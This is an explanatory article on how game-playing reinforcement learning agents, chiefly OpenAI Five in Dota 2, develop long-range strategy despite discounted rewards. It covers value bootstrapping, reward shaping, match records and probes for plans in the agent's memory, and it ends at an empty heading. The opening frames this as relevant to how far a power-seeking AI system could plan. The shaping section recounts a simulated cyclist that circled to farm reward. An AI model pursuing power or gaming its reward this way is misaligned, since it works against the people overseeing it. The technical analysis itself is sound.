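# Long-range strategy in game-playing agents trained on short reward horizons

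## What a reward horizon is and how a distant reward reaches an early move

OpenAI (2018) reported training OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, with a setting that halved a reward's weight for every five minutes of delay. A match lasts about 45 minutes, so at the opening move the final victory carried roughly 0.2 per cent of its full weight. The program still made trades whose benefits take a long time to arrive, such as giving up the safest part of its own territory in exchange for control of the opponent's.

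Several other game-playing agents also learned strategies that extended beyond their reward horizons, although not all well-known game-playing agents were trained with such a discount. This matters outside games because, if short-horizon training produced only short-range behaviour, it would limit what a power-seeking AI system could do over months or years.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

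Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities for its next action, and training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one match. For games with opponents, developers often use self-play, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself and so faces stronger opponents as it improves.

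Training aims at the return, which is a weighted sum of all the rewards that follow a given moment:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so every reward in the episode counts in full if γ = 1, and later rewards count less if γ is below 1.

A discount factor is hard to read by itself, because its effect depends on how long a step lasts. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper on OpenAI Five, convert it into game time with

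H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the time per step and H is the reward horizon. The formula comes from adding up the weights: 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted future weighs as much as 1/(1 − γ) steps at full weight. Nothing drops to zero at H. A reward at that delay still has about 37 per cent of its weight. The half-life, the delay at which half the weight remains, is about 0.693 × H when γ is close to 1 (0.693 being the natural logarithm of 2).

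OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds. At γ = 0.998, this gives a horizon of 67 seconds and a half-life of 46 seconds. At γ = 0.9997, the setting behind the five-minute figure, the horizon is 7.4 minutes. This small increase in γ lengthens the horizon almost sevenfold. "A half-life of five minutes" and "a horizon of seven minutes" describe the same training, so it helps to check which measure an author is using. This was long by the standards of 2018. OpenAI compared it with the papers that introduced PPO and Rainbow, two widely used learning algorithms, where the longest half-lives were 0.5 and 4.4 seconds.

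### Update length, reward horizon and game length

Discussions of "short-horizon training" often confuse three different lengths: how much play one training update covers, how far ahead a reward still counts, and how long the game lasts. In OpenAI Five, these differed by orders of magnitude. According to Berner and colleagues, the machines that played the games sent data in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, and the optimiser worked on samples of 16 steps, about two seconds of play. The reward horizon was minutes long, and a full game lasted about 20,000 steps.

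The developers kept the update length short so that the network would train on recent data. Early in the project they waited for whole games to finish before training on them, and by then the data could be several hours and thousands of updates out of date. Gradients (the directions in which to adjust the network) computed from such data were often useless or harmful.

These lengths can vary independently. An agent that trains on two-second samples with γ = 1 has a reward horizon as long as the game. An agent could also train on complete recordings of matches but, with a small γ, give weight only to rewards in the next few seconds. Readers therefore can't infer how far ahead an agent's training counted rewards from a statement that it "only saw 30 seconds at a time."

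### How value travels backwards

A learned value function connects a short update to a distant reward by estimating the discounted reward still to come from a given situation. When a segment of play is cut off, the training procedure uses this estimate in place of the rewards that would have followed. The value function learns in the same way, from its own later estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

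A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a game passes through positions A, B and C in that order, and the move out of C wins and earns a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and let all estimates start at zero. After each move, the agent replaces its estimate for the position it has just left with the reward it received plus 0.9 times its estimate for the position it has reached. (Practical systems shift the estimate only part of the way, which slows the process down but leads to the same place.)

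| Games played | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first game, only the move out of C earns a reward, which raises the value of C to 1. In the second, the move from B to C earns no reward but leads to a position the agent now values at 1, so B rises to 0.9. In the third, A rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each update covered only one move, but the value of A now reflects a win three moves away. A policy that learns from these values gets credit for reaching A long before the win.

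From the fourth game on, the value of A stays at 0.81, which is correct for that win at γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.5, the same procedure settles at 0.25 for A, so an agent that could take a reward of 0.3 at A would do so and give up the win. Bootstrapping can carry a reward back further than the length of a single update, but it cannot restore the weight that discounting removes, because the discount applies at every backward step.

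*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) separates the two effects in a control problem where the learner cannot observe everything relevant. A parameter λ sets how much observed cost the learner adds up before it relies on its value estimate. Raising λ to 0.95 barely helped, but raising it to 0.99 removed the excess cost. Even as λ approached 1, the learned control setting ended at 1.55, while the best setting was 1.649. The paper attributes the remaining difference to discounting, because training minimised discounted cost while the evaluation measured average cost. The difference is small in that problem but may not be in a 45-minute game.

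Bootstrapping also introduces a problem, because estimates built on other estimates inherit their errors. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that on an undiscounted chain of positions, the error in a value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors at all later positions. If those errors are nearly independent noise, the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over 20,000 steps, a typical one-step error of 0.005 would add up to about 0.7 at the start, on a scale where a win is worth 1. A discount factor γ below 1 limits the accumulation to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is one reason to accept a discount even in a game where only the final result matters.

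Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, observed the problem in an undiscounted "combination lock", a chain of 256 to 4,096 states in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the chain grew, performance fell faster for a learner that bootstrapped after every step than for one that first added up 64 steps of reward. Both papers concern learning from a fixed store of past data. An agent in self-play can correct its estimates by playing new games, so the results are better read as evidence that long chains are hard than as a limit on how far back value can propagate.

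### When a discount changes the choice

Discounting changes an agent's choices only when nearer and more distant rewards compete, so it does not by itself make the agent short-sighted. If two moves lead to rewards at the same delay, the discount shrinks both rewards by the same factor and the moves' ranking does not change.

This makes the kind of reward important. A sparse reward comes only with the final result, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the agent has nothing nearer to pursue instead. An opening move that raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points remains the better move under any positive discount factor, provided it does not change the length of the game. But discounting weakens the learning signal. With a half-life of five minutes and 45 minutes to go, the move's advantage in the value function is only about 0.0002, and the agent has to detect this difference despite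 the luck of individual games and errors in its estimates.

Discounting a sparse reward also favours quicker wins. With a half-life of five minutes, a win in 20 minutes counts four times as much as a win in 30, so an agent that maximised this return perfectly would prefer a 30 per cent chance of winning in 20 minutes to a certain win in 30. If a loss earns −1, the discount also gives the agent a reason to postpone defeat. These effects distort the agent's style and its attitude to risk, but winning remains the only source of positive reward, so an early sacrifice that makes a win more likely can still be worthwhile.

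Shaped reward adds rewards for intermediate achievements such as gold or captured towers, which give an untrained agent useful feedback long before it first wins against serious opposition. But near and far rewards then compete, and at the start of a long game the near ones can count for much more. With a five-minute half-life, an immediate reward of 0.01 outweighs a certain win worth 1 that lies 45 minutes ahead. Whether this harms the agent's play depends on what the intermediate rewards are for. Gold makes the agent stronger and fallen towers open the way to the enemy base, so an agent that collects these rewards is usually also getting closer to winning. Rewards for something unrelated to the result would lead it away from winning.

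### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Even a reward for apparent progress can produce the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, retells a case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

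Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for every move from s to s′ adds to the ordinary reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a bonus when it makes progress and loses it when it retreats. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted by one step, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step along any course of play. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, the bonuses for the whole episode add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting position. Every action in a given situation therefore shifts in value by the same amount, and the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

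This proves the theorem that a policy is optimal with the shaping if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the problem. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the best policy. Later proofs extend the theorem to games with several players, where this form of shaping does not change the Nash equilibria (the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone).

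The theorem's guarantee holds at a fixed γ, so it preserves the best policy for the discounted problem, which may already differ from the best policy for winning the match. The theorem also does not cover typical rewards for kills or gold, which lack the required form because the agent keeps them after the advantage is gone. Such rewards may still work very well in practice.

Unlike bootstrapping, the potential can shorten the horizon an agent needs. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) point out in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that if the potential equals the true optimal value function, an agent that considers only its next reward chooses correctly, because that reward contains all the long-term information it needs. Their method lowers the discount factor from γ to γ̃ and adds (γ − γ̃) × h(s′) to the reward at each move, where h is a prior guess at the value function. If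 the guess is perfect, the added reward exactly replaces the weight that the lower discount factor removes.

One example is a chain of ten states, where halving a discount factor of 0.9 made the best policy short-sighted. Using the values of a policy that moved at random as a guess at future reward restored the right behaviour. Those values were far too low, but they rose and fell in the right places. Using the short-sighted policy's values instead did not help. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes a similar dependence on the guess in earlier work on balancing a pole on a moving cart. A discount factor of zero was enough with a value function taken from simulation, but it had to be raised again when the value function was inaccurate. A short reward horizon therefore allows long-range behaviour to the extent that the near rewards carry reliable information about the far outcome.

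### What counts as long-range strategy

Long-range strategy here means behaviour that accepts a loss now for a gain much later in the game. Evidence for it must show both the loss and the delayed gain, as when a player abandons territory it could have held and benefits many minutes later. Winning a long match is not enough, since an agent might win through a series of moves that each make up for any loss within seconds. Strategic reach is the length of time between a behaviour and the outcomes it effectively serves.

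Neither definition requires the agent to have a plan. In the chain above, an agent choosing among several moves at A only has to compare the values of the positions they lead to. It will head towards the win without representing C or the moves that follow. Even a learner that keeps a plain table of values for noughts and crosses learns to set traps several moves deep, although it has no model of its opponent and never searches ahead. It can do this because, over earlier games, the values in its table came to reflect what tends to happen later from each position. An agent may also form explicit plans, but finding out requires looking inside it, because agents with and without a plan can make the same sacrifice on the board.

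## OpenAI Five, trained with a reward horizon of minutes

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Three lanes connect the bases, and computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, constantly march along them. Towers protect each lane, and barracks stand further back. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that make them stronger. Players must therefore keep choosing between collecting gold, which they call farming, and attacking.

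OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in a game of Go. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network had a memory that it updated at every step, but it did not search through possible continuations before acting. OpenAI trained it from random parameters through self-play, with 80 per cent of games against the latest version of itself and the rest against older versions.

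### Time scales in training

The following table compares the update lengths from the previous section with the other time scales that Berner and colleagues report. Only the reward horizon is anywhere near the length of a match.

| What the length measures | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 0.133 seconds |
| Stretch of play used for backpropagation | 16 | 2 seconds |
| Typical reach of the advantage estimate (λ = 0.95) | about 20 | 3 seconds |
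| Segment of play sent for training | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Reward horizon at the start of the run | 450 | 60 seconds |
| Reward horizon at the end of the run | 6,300 | 840 seconds |
| A typical match | about 20,000 | 45 minutes |

Backpropagation calculates how each parameter of a network contributed to its output. In a network with a memory, it has to trace that contribution back through earlier memory states, and here it stopped after 16 steps. Training therefore directly improved the network's memory only for information that was useful within about two seconds. This limit mattered less because the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game at every step, so it did not have to remember, for example, that a tower had fallen ten minutes earlier.

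The advantage estimate determines how much credit an action receives. It starts from the "surprise" at each step, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The estimate then adds up the surprises that follow an action, and each step of delay multiplies their weight by γλ:

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

With λ = 0.95, a surprise 20 steps later has about 36 per cent of its full weight, and one at the end of a 34-second segment has almost none. An action whose benefit comes ten minutes later must therefore get nearly all its credit within seconds, from the value function. Suppose that a hero who leaves a lane loses 0.1 of reward from gold over the next few seconds, but the value function's estimate for the new situation is 0.3 higher. The gain exceeds the loss, so training makes leaving more likely. If the estimate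 doesn't reflect the later benefit, training makes leaving less likely, however much it would have helped.

The rewards that the value function could learn to count depended on the reward horizon, which OpenAI raised from 60 to 840 seconds over the ten months of training. The often-quoted half-life of five minutes belongs to the version that OpenAI described in June 2018. The final horizon corresponds to γ ≈ 0.99984 and a half-life of 9.7 minutes. The following table gives the weight, at the opening move, of a win 45 minutes later. It also covers Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019, and a small experiment that gave reward only for winning.

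| Training setting | Reward horizon | Half-life | Weight of a win at minute 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, start of the run | 60 seconds | 42 seconds | practically zero |
| Rerun, start | 180 seconds | 2.1 minutes | 0.00003% |
| Rerun, end | 360 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 0.06% |
| June 2018 version | 444 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Five, end of the run | 840 seconds | 9.7 minutes | 4% |
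| Win-only experiment | 1 hour | 42 minutes | 47% |

The final setting gave the win about twenty times as much weight as the June 2018 setting, but that was still only 4 per cent. The weight is greater in shorter games. In a 21-minute game, the length of one of OpenAI Five's two wins over the world champions, the weight at the opening is about 23 per cent.

### Sacrifices and patience in play

The June 2018 version repeatedly gave up its safe lane, where a team's heroes are normally least exposed, in exchange for the opponent's. According to OpenAI, this forced the fighting onto the side of the map that the opponent found harder to defend. Professional teams had adopted the tactic only in the previous few years, and OpenAI Five had no human games to copy it from. William Lee, a professional commentator known as Blitz, said he had learned it from a professional team after eight years of play.

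The same version gave up farming to attack towers. Gathering several heroes in front of a tower takes time they could spend earning gold, but it gives the team control of more of the map. OpenAI took this as support for its belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

Later versions also became more patient. According to Berner and colleagues, the agent at first preferred large fights to building up resources. If it gained an early advantage, it won quickly, often in under 20 minutes. If it fell behind, it could not recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. With more training, it began to concentrate gold in its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. Avoiding fights in this way gives up territory and the chance of quick kills in exchange for strength that a team can use only later.

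Other habits are harder to interpret. OpenAI Five used consumable items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. This could be a sign of a short reward horizon, or it could be good judgement if humans save too much.

The agents went through one clearly short-sighted stage, in which all five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because nobody collected the gold in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random during training and penalising them for leaving. It later compared training with and without these assignments and found little difference, so the agents may well have stopped grouping together without them.

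These behaviors roughly fit the definition of long-range strategy, since the agent accepted a loss for a later gain. How much later is uncertain, because OpenAI did not measure how long the sacrifices took to produce a gain. Berner and colleagues call the agent's style "difficult to analyze rigorously" and rely mostly on the impressions of human players. Their descriptions support the claim that the agent's strategy extended over several minutes, but do not show that a choice at minute 2 served a win at minute 45.

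### Results and restrictions

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in games lasting 38 and 21 minutes. Later that month, Berner and colleagues let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. It lost 42 games to 29 different teams.

Of OpenAI Five's 7,215 wins in the public games, 3,140 were games that the human players abandoned, some before play had begun. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, which is still 99 per cent. A more serious limitation is that most of the public opponents were much weaker than OG, and a team can beat weak opponents through better fighting alone. The public games tested whether people could find a trick that reliably defeated the agent, and few did.

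All these games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 heroes to choose from instead of 117 and without a few items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI also wrote fixed rules for some of the agent's decisions, including which items each hero bought and in what order, which abilities it improved, and how the courier that delivers items behaved.

Choosing which items to save up for is one of the main long-term decisions a Dota player makes, and OpenAI Five followed item rules that people had written in advance. It had to learn how to earn gold and how to use the strength its items gave it, but not which items would be worth having half an hour later. OpenAI believed that the agent could have played even better without the scripts, but did not test this because the agent was already superhuman with them.

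### Rewards that stood in for the win

Most of OpenAI Five's reward came from events that happen long before a match ends. The developers chose them at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterwards. These are the main entries in the reward table that Berner and colleagues published:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | every hero on the team |
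| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero |
| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | every hero |
| Reducing the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | every hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero who gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | the hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |

Buildings paid two-thirds of their reward gradually as they lost health, so an attack on a tower began to pay before the tower fell.

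OpenAI adjusted these numbers in three ways. First, the training program subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so one team's gain was always the other's loss. Second, a setting called "team spirit" controlled how much of each hero's individual reward was shared with its teammates. OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 1, where the five heroes shared all rewards equally. Third, every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40 per cent for each ten minutes of game time. Without this correction, training would have concentrated on the late game, when heroes are much stronger and collect far more gold.

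The win itself could have done little to guide the opening. A "last hit", the blow that kills a creep and earns its gold, was worth about 0.4 in total, or 0.08 to each hero when the team shared all rewards. The difference between winning and losing was 10 per hero, because a win counted as 5 and a loss as −5 after the subtraction. With the final discount, that difference was worth 0.4 per hero at the opening of a 45-minute game, the same as five last hits by the team. With the June 2018 discount, it was worth a quarter of one last hit, and a moment of clumsy play could easily change an agent's reward by that much.

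The intermediate rewards divided the long delay between the opening and the win into shorter ones. Gold helps a team win fights, and winning fights helps it destroy towers. Each of these events was rewarded directly or soon led to one that was. A value function with a ten-minute horizon could therefore learn that early gold leads to towers, even if the end of the match was discounted to almost nothing. The time correction also made winning more important relative to the other rewards as a game went on. Destroying a barracks at minute 45 gave a reward of only about 0.6, while winning still gave 5, so the win became the dominant reward at about the time it came within reach.

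This makes the attacks on towers look less far-sighted. Destroying an outer tower gave each hero a reward of 2.25, as much as 28 last hits by the team. If each of the five heroes missed five last hits while they gathered and attacked, the team still came out ahead as soon as the tower fell, perhaps a minute or two later. Giving up gold for territory takes a long time to help a team win the match, but OpenAI Five was rewarded for it fairly quickly. Much of the foresight was in the reward table, where the developers had encoded experienced players' knowledge of which achievements lead to victory.

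The exchange of safe lanes is better evidence of learned foresight. The reward table had no entry for holding a lane or for forcing the enemy to fight in an awkward place. The agent had to learn that such positions led to more gold and more towers, and to accept losing its own lane in the meantime, though it still only had to look ahead as far as destroying those towers.

Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards only loosely on potential-based shaping, so that method's guarantee did not apply, and the rewards did not match the goal of winning exactly. While tracking down a fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered version. Its shaped reward stayed about the same, which the developers believe is why training had never found the improvement.

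### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn without the intermediate rewards. In a small-scale run, they rewarded it only for the final result and raised the reward horizon to one hour (γ = 0.99996). They rated it with TrueSkill, on a scale where random play scored 0 and an agent rated about 8.3 points above another won about 80 per cent of their games. The win-only agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program that could beat beginners and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG.

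The agent therefore learned a great deal from a single number at the end of each game, which surprised the developers, but it needed much more experience than an agent trained with the usual rewards. OpenAI had seen a similar result in an earlier experiment, when it rewarded an agent only for winning in a simpler, one-on-one version of the game. Training took about ten times as long, and the agent reached the level of semi-professional players but stayed below OpenAI's best program for that version.

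The win-only agent in the five-player game was weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, as one would expect if value spreads backwards from the win. With more training, its opening might have caught up. The run was much smaller than the main one, so its final rating does not show how far this approach could go. The run also changed both the rewards and the horizon, so it cannot show how well an agent would do with sparse rewards and a horizon of a few minutes.

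### What a longer horizon added

If the intermediate rewards had been perfect substitutes for winning, a short horizon would have been enough. Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon more directly by taking an agent trained at 180 seconds and continuing to train copies of it at several horizons, including 180 seconds for comparison. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to have any long-range plans that a longer horizon could improve. They measured how often each copy beat the original agent.

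The copies with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. Berner and colleagues concluded that training could assign credit correctly over that span and produce behaviour that served rewards that far ahead.

The experiment shows that the agent lost games because of its three-minute horizon. At that setting, the reward for a tower that will fall in ten minutes has less than 4 per cent of its full weight, while at 840 seconds it has almost half. But the experiment cannot show which distant rewards the agent used, because the rewards were the same in every copy and a longer horizon gives more weight to all of them. The agent might have taken more account of the win itself, or planned for towers and gold further ahead.

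A second piece of evidence, Rerun, seems at first to point the other way. OpenAI trained this new agent from scratch on the final version of the game after the match against OG. Its horizon was 180 seconds for the first 20 days, then rose to 360 seconds and stayed there. After two months of training, with about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had a horizon of 840 seconds.

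Rerun's advantage probably came from avoiding OpenAI Five's training history, so it does not show that the shorter horizon was better. OpenAI Five had trained for ten months while its developers repeatedly changed the game, the network and the training settings, and they had transferred its parameters to a new version of the system more than twenty times. Its progress had levelled off below what a fresh start could reach. Rerun's opponent was also another program trained in a similar way, rather than a human team that might have looked for weaknesses in Rerun's long-range play.

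Rerun shows that an agent with a reward half-life of just over four minutes could play at least as well as the version that beat the world champions. At the start of a game, a win 45 minutes away had about 0.06 per cent of its full weight. Berner and colleagues list the increase in horizon from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that mattered little, although they also expected Rerun to improve further once they had raised its horizon. Both views fit the horizon experiment, in which the largest gains came from the first few extra minutes.

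### The losses of August 2018

The main case against OpenAI Five's long-range play rests on its losses to two professional teams in August 2018, the summer before its success. Both came at The International, the game's annual world championship. The Register (2018) reported that OpenAI Five seemed to have lost to the first team, Brazil's paiN Gaming, because it lacked the humans' long-term strategy. Berner and colleagues' list of major matches gives context for the two defeats.

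| Date | Opponent | Wins (length in minutes) | Losses (length in minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 15, 21, 24, 32 | none |
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 39, 49 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | none | 52, 46 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 32, 48, 49 | none |
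| January 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 26, 28 | none |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 17, 28, 32 | none |
| April 2019 | OG | 21, 38 | none |

Up to the end of August 2018, OpenAI Five won every game that ended within 32 minutes and lost every game that lasted longer than 35. This record is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent played the opening well and the later stages poorly, because evenly matched games tend to last longer, and a strong opponent will both survive the early attacks and win more often.

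Some observers had already suspected such a weakness after the games on 5 August. In the forum discussion *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, the pseudonymous writer gwern thought that the agent might concentrate on the early game at the expense of the rest. Gwern argued that its training method should have made very long-range planning hard to learn, and that human teams might be able to survive the first rush and win later. Another participant objected that attacking early might be the best way to play. Gwern conceded that it might be, but pointed to the third game, in which many viewers had seen the agent struggle to follow any coherent strategy in the middle and late stages.

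The third game was unusual, however, because the audience had chosen the agent's heroes and deliberately given it a bad team (OpenAI, 2018). Before the game began, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9 per cent. A poor performance from that position is weak evidence of how the agent would play a long game on equal terms.

The defeats at The International are more informative. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that OpenAI Five was in contention for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Against paiN Gaming, it recovered some ground mid-game and then lost to what OpenAI called "high-level strategic pushes". The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018) gives the most specific description of a long-range failure. In the other game, the Chinese team let one player collect gold and slowly build up his hero while the other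 four kept the agent busy. The agent did not seem to react, and late in the game that hero helped defeat it. Mike Cook, a researcher on AI and games at the University of Falmouth, told The Verge that this was a natural way for humans to play but "extreme long-term planning" for the bots.

The defeats had other possible causes. Until shortly before the event, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, and the steady supply of healing items encouraged OpenAI Five to attack without pause. OpenAI then switched to the normal rule, a single courier that the enemy can kill, and had only six days to train with it. OpenAI did not think this change had caused the losses and instead blamed insufficient training, remaining bugs and the scripted parts of the system. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* also describes both human teams trapping heroes in positions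 that the agent had not learned to escape. Such failures come from unfamiliar situations and would occur with any reward horizon.

The Verge's article also reports, from OpenAI, that the agent had a "reward half-life" of 14 minutes, which helps to separate these explanations. Fourteen minutes is 840 seconds, exactly the final horizon in the later technical paper, so "half-life" in the article probably means the horizon. A true half-life of 14 minutes would require a horizon of about 20 minutes, longer than any that Berner and colleagues report for OpenAI Five. If the 14 minutes was the horizon, the version that lost in August 2018 had the same reward horizon as the version that beat OG.

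The main change was the amount of training. In its account of the match against OG, OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute. The agent's experience grew from about 10,000 to about 45,000 years of self-play, and the later version won 99.9 per cent of games against the version that had played at The International. OpenAI also doubled the size of the network's memory, gave the agent control of more actions and adapted it to new versions of the game. The learning algorithm stayed the same, though, and the agent beat professional teams at this restricted version of Dota 2 without a separate system for planning. After the earlier defeats, Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had told The Verge that long-term thinking would need new systems designed for it.

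OpenAI Five was therefore probably weak at long-range play in August 2018, as critics said, but its training method could produce stronger long-range play. By October it was winning games of 48 and 49 minutes against a professional team, and the final version had learned to retreat and rebuild when behind. It is still unclear whether it ever matched the best human players at planning over 20 minutes or more. It won most of its later games in under 35 minutes, and it may have ended many of them through its skill in fights before opponents could benefit from a slow build-up.

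## Looking for plans inside trained game players

When OpenAI Five gave up gold to gather its heroes in front of a tower, it may have represented the tower's fall in advance and chosen its moves to bring that about. Or it may have learned only that approaching a weakly defended tower is a good move in one situation and attacking is a good move in the next. Unfamiliar situations might reveal the difference. An agent that works out consequences could still act with foresight there, while learned responses would help only if they happened to carry over.

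### What would count as evidence of a plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. On this account, an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by these plans when it acts.

Researchers look for plans in a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each step. They usually train a probe, a small separate model, to predict something from those activations, such as where a hero will be in a minute. If the probe succeeds, that information can be decoded from the activations.

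A probe's ability to predict what happens next from a game player's activations is weak evidence of a plan. An observer can predict where a rolling ball will stop from its position and speed, but the ball has no plan. Similarly, the activations describe the current situation, which together with the player's habits determines much of what happens next, so the probe may be computing the forecast itself. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on the raw observations alone and comparing the two. Even if the network computes a forecast, it may not use it to choose actions. Testing this requires changing the activations and watching the behaviour. If researchers edit the activations to encode a different route and the agent takes it, the information guides its actions.

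### Reading OpenAI Five's memory

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) probed the agent they had helped to build. They reasoned that any plans should be detectable in the network's memory, because it was one of the few mechanisms that could keep a hero's actions consistent over longer stretches of play. They trained small networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from a hero's memory at each step, including the destruction of towers, the hero's arrival at a location, kills, deaths and income.

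The decoders needed labels, meaning the correct answers to train on. For an event such as a tower's fall, the label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor γ for each step further back:

y(t) = max(γ × y(t+1), x(t)),

where x(t) is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 − 1/900, a tower that will fall in 30 seconds has a label of 0.78, and one that will fall in 90 seconds has a label of 0.47.

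The event usually fell outside the 34-second segment of play that a decoder trained on, so Raiman and colleagues bootstrapped the labels from the decoder's own predictions, as is done when training a value function. If the decoder predicted 0.6 at the end of a segment, for example, the label at the start was about 0.45.

Raiman and colleagues then tested decoders for successive versions of the agent on 1,000 self-play games. They turned each decoder's output into a yes-or-no prediction, using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. Predictions of the team's own successes against enemy buildings were most accurate around version 10,000. Predictions of the enemy's successes kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Decoders for later versions also made their first correct prediction earlier.

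Raiman and colleagues concluded that the agent planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, though in their abstract they use the looser term "minutes". In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. The team was about to complete it 55 seconds later. By then the decoders were also predicting the fall of towers inside the enemy base, and the team attacked those towers after another 29 seconds.

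The upper end of that range is weak evidence of how far ahead the agent could plan, because the decoders' discount gives a horizon of two minutes, while the agent's own reward horizon had reached 14 minutes. A tower that would fall in five minutes had a label of 0.08, and one that would fall in ten had a label below 0.01, almost the same as a tower that would never fall. The agent's memory could have contained a plan for the whole match, but these decoders could hardly have found it.

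The results also leave open whether the agent had a plan at all. Raiman and colleagues did not compare their decoders with ones that read only the current observations, which may be enough to predict an attack. If five heroes are walking towards a tower, for example, they will probably attack it soon. The improvement over training shows that the memory came to hold more useful information, but that could be a better description of the present. A decoder could even predict enemy attacks from the team's memory, although the team did not plan those attacks. Raiman and colleagues also did not alter the memory to see whether the heroes would choose another target.

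### Attacks that the agent abandoned

Berner and colleagues ask whether the agent planned to attack a tower or just dealt as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. Their closest evidence comes from attacks the agent broke off. In the first game against OG, two heroes attacked a tower in the bottom lane, and the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. Human heroes then chased them away, and the predictions fell back to zero. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. In another attack, all five heroes had nearly destroyed a middle-lane tower when a few defenders arrived. Most of the attackers chased the defenders away from the tower, and the predictions for those heroes dropped.

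Raiman and colleagues describe a similar case in the second game. The decoders predicted that the team would go on from one tower to attack another at the edge of the enemy base. When an enemy hero came to defend it, 36 seconds after the prediction appeared, the decoders stopped predicting the attack.

These cases show that the predictions tracked the agent's changing behaviour rather than just the nearest building. This pattern could come from an agent that revised its plan when defenders arrived, or from one with no plan that had learned to attack undefended towers and respond to nearby enemies.

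### A forecast of the whole match

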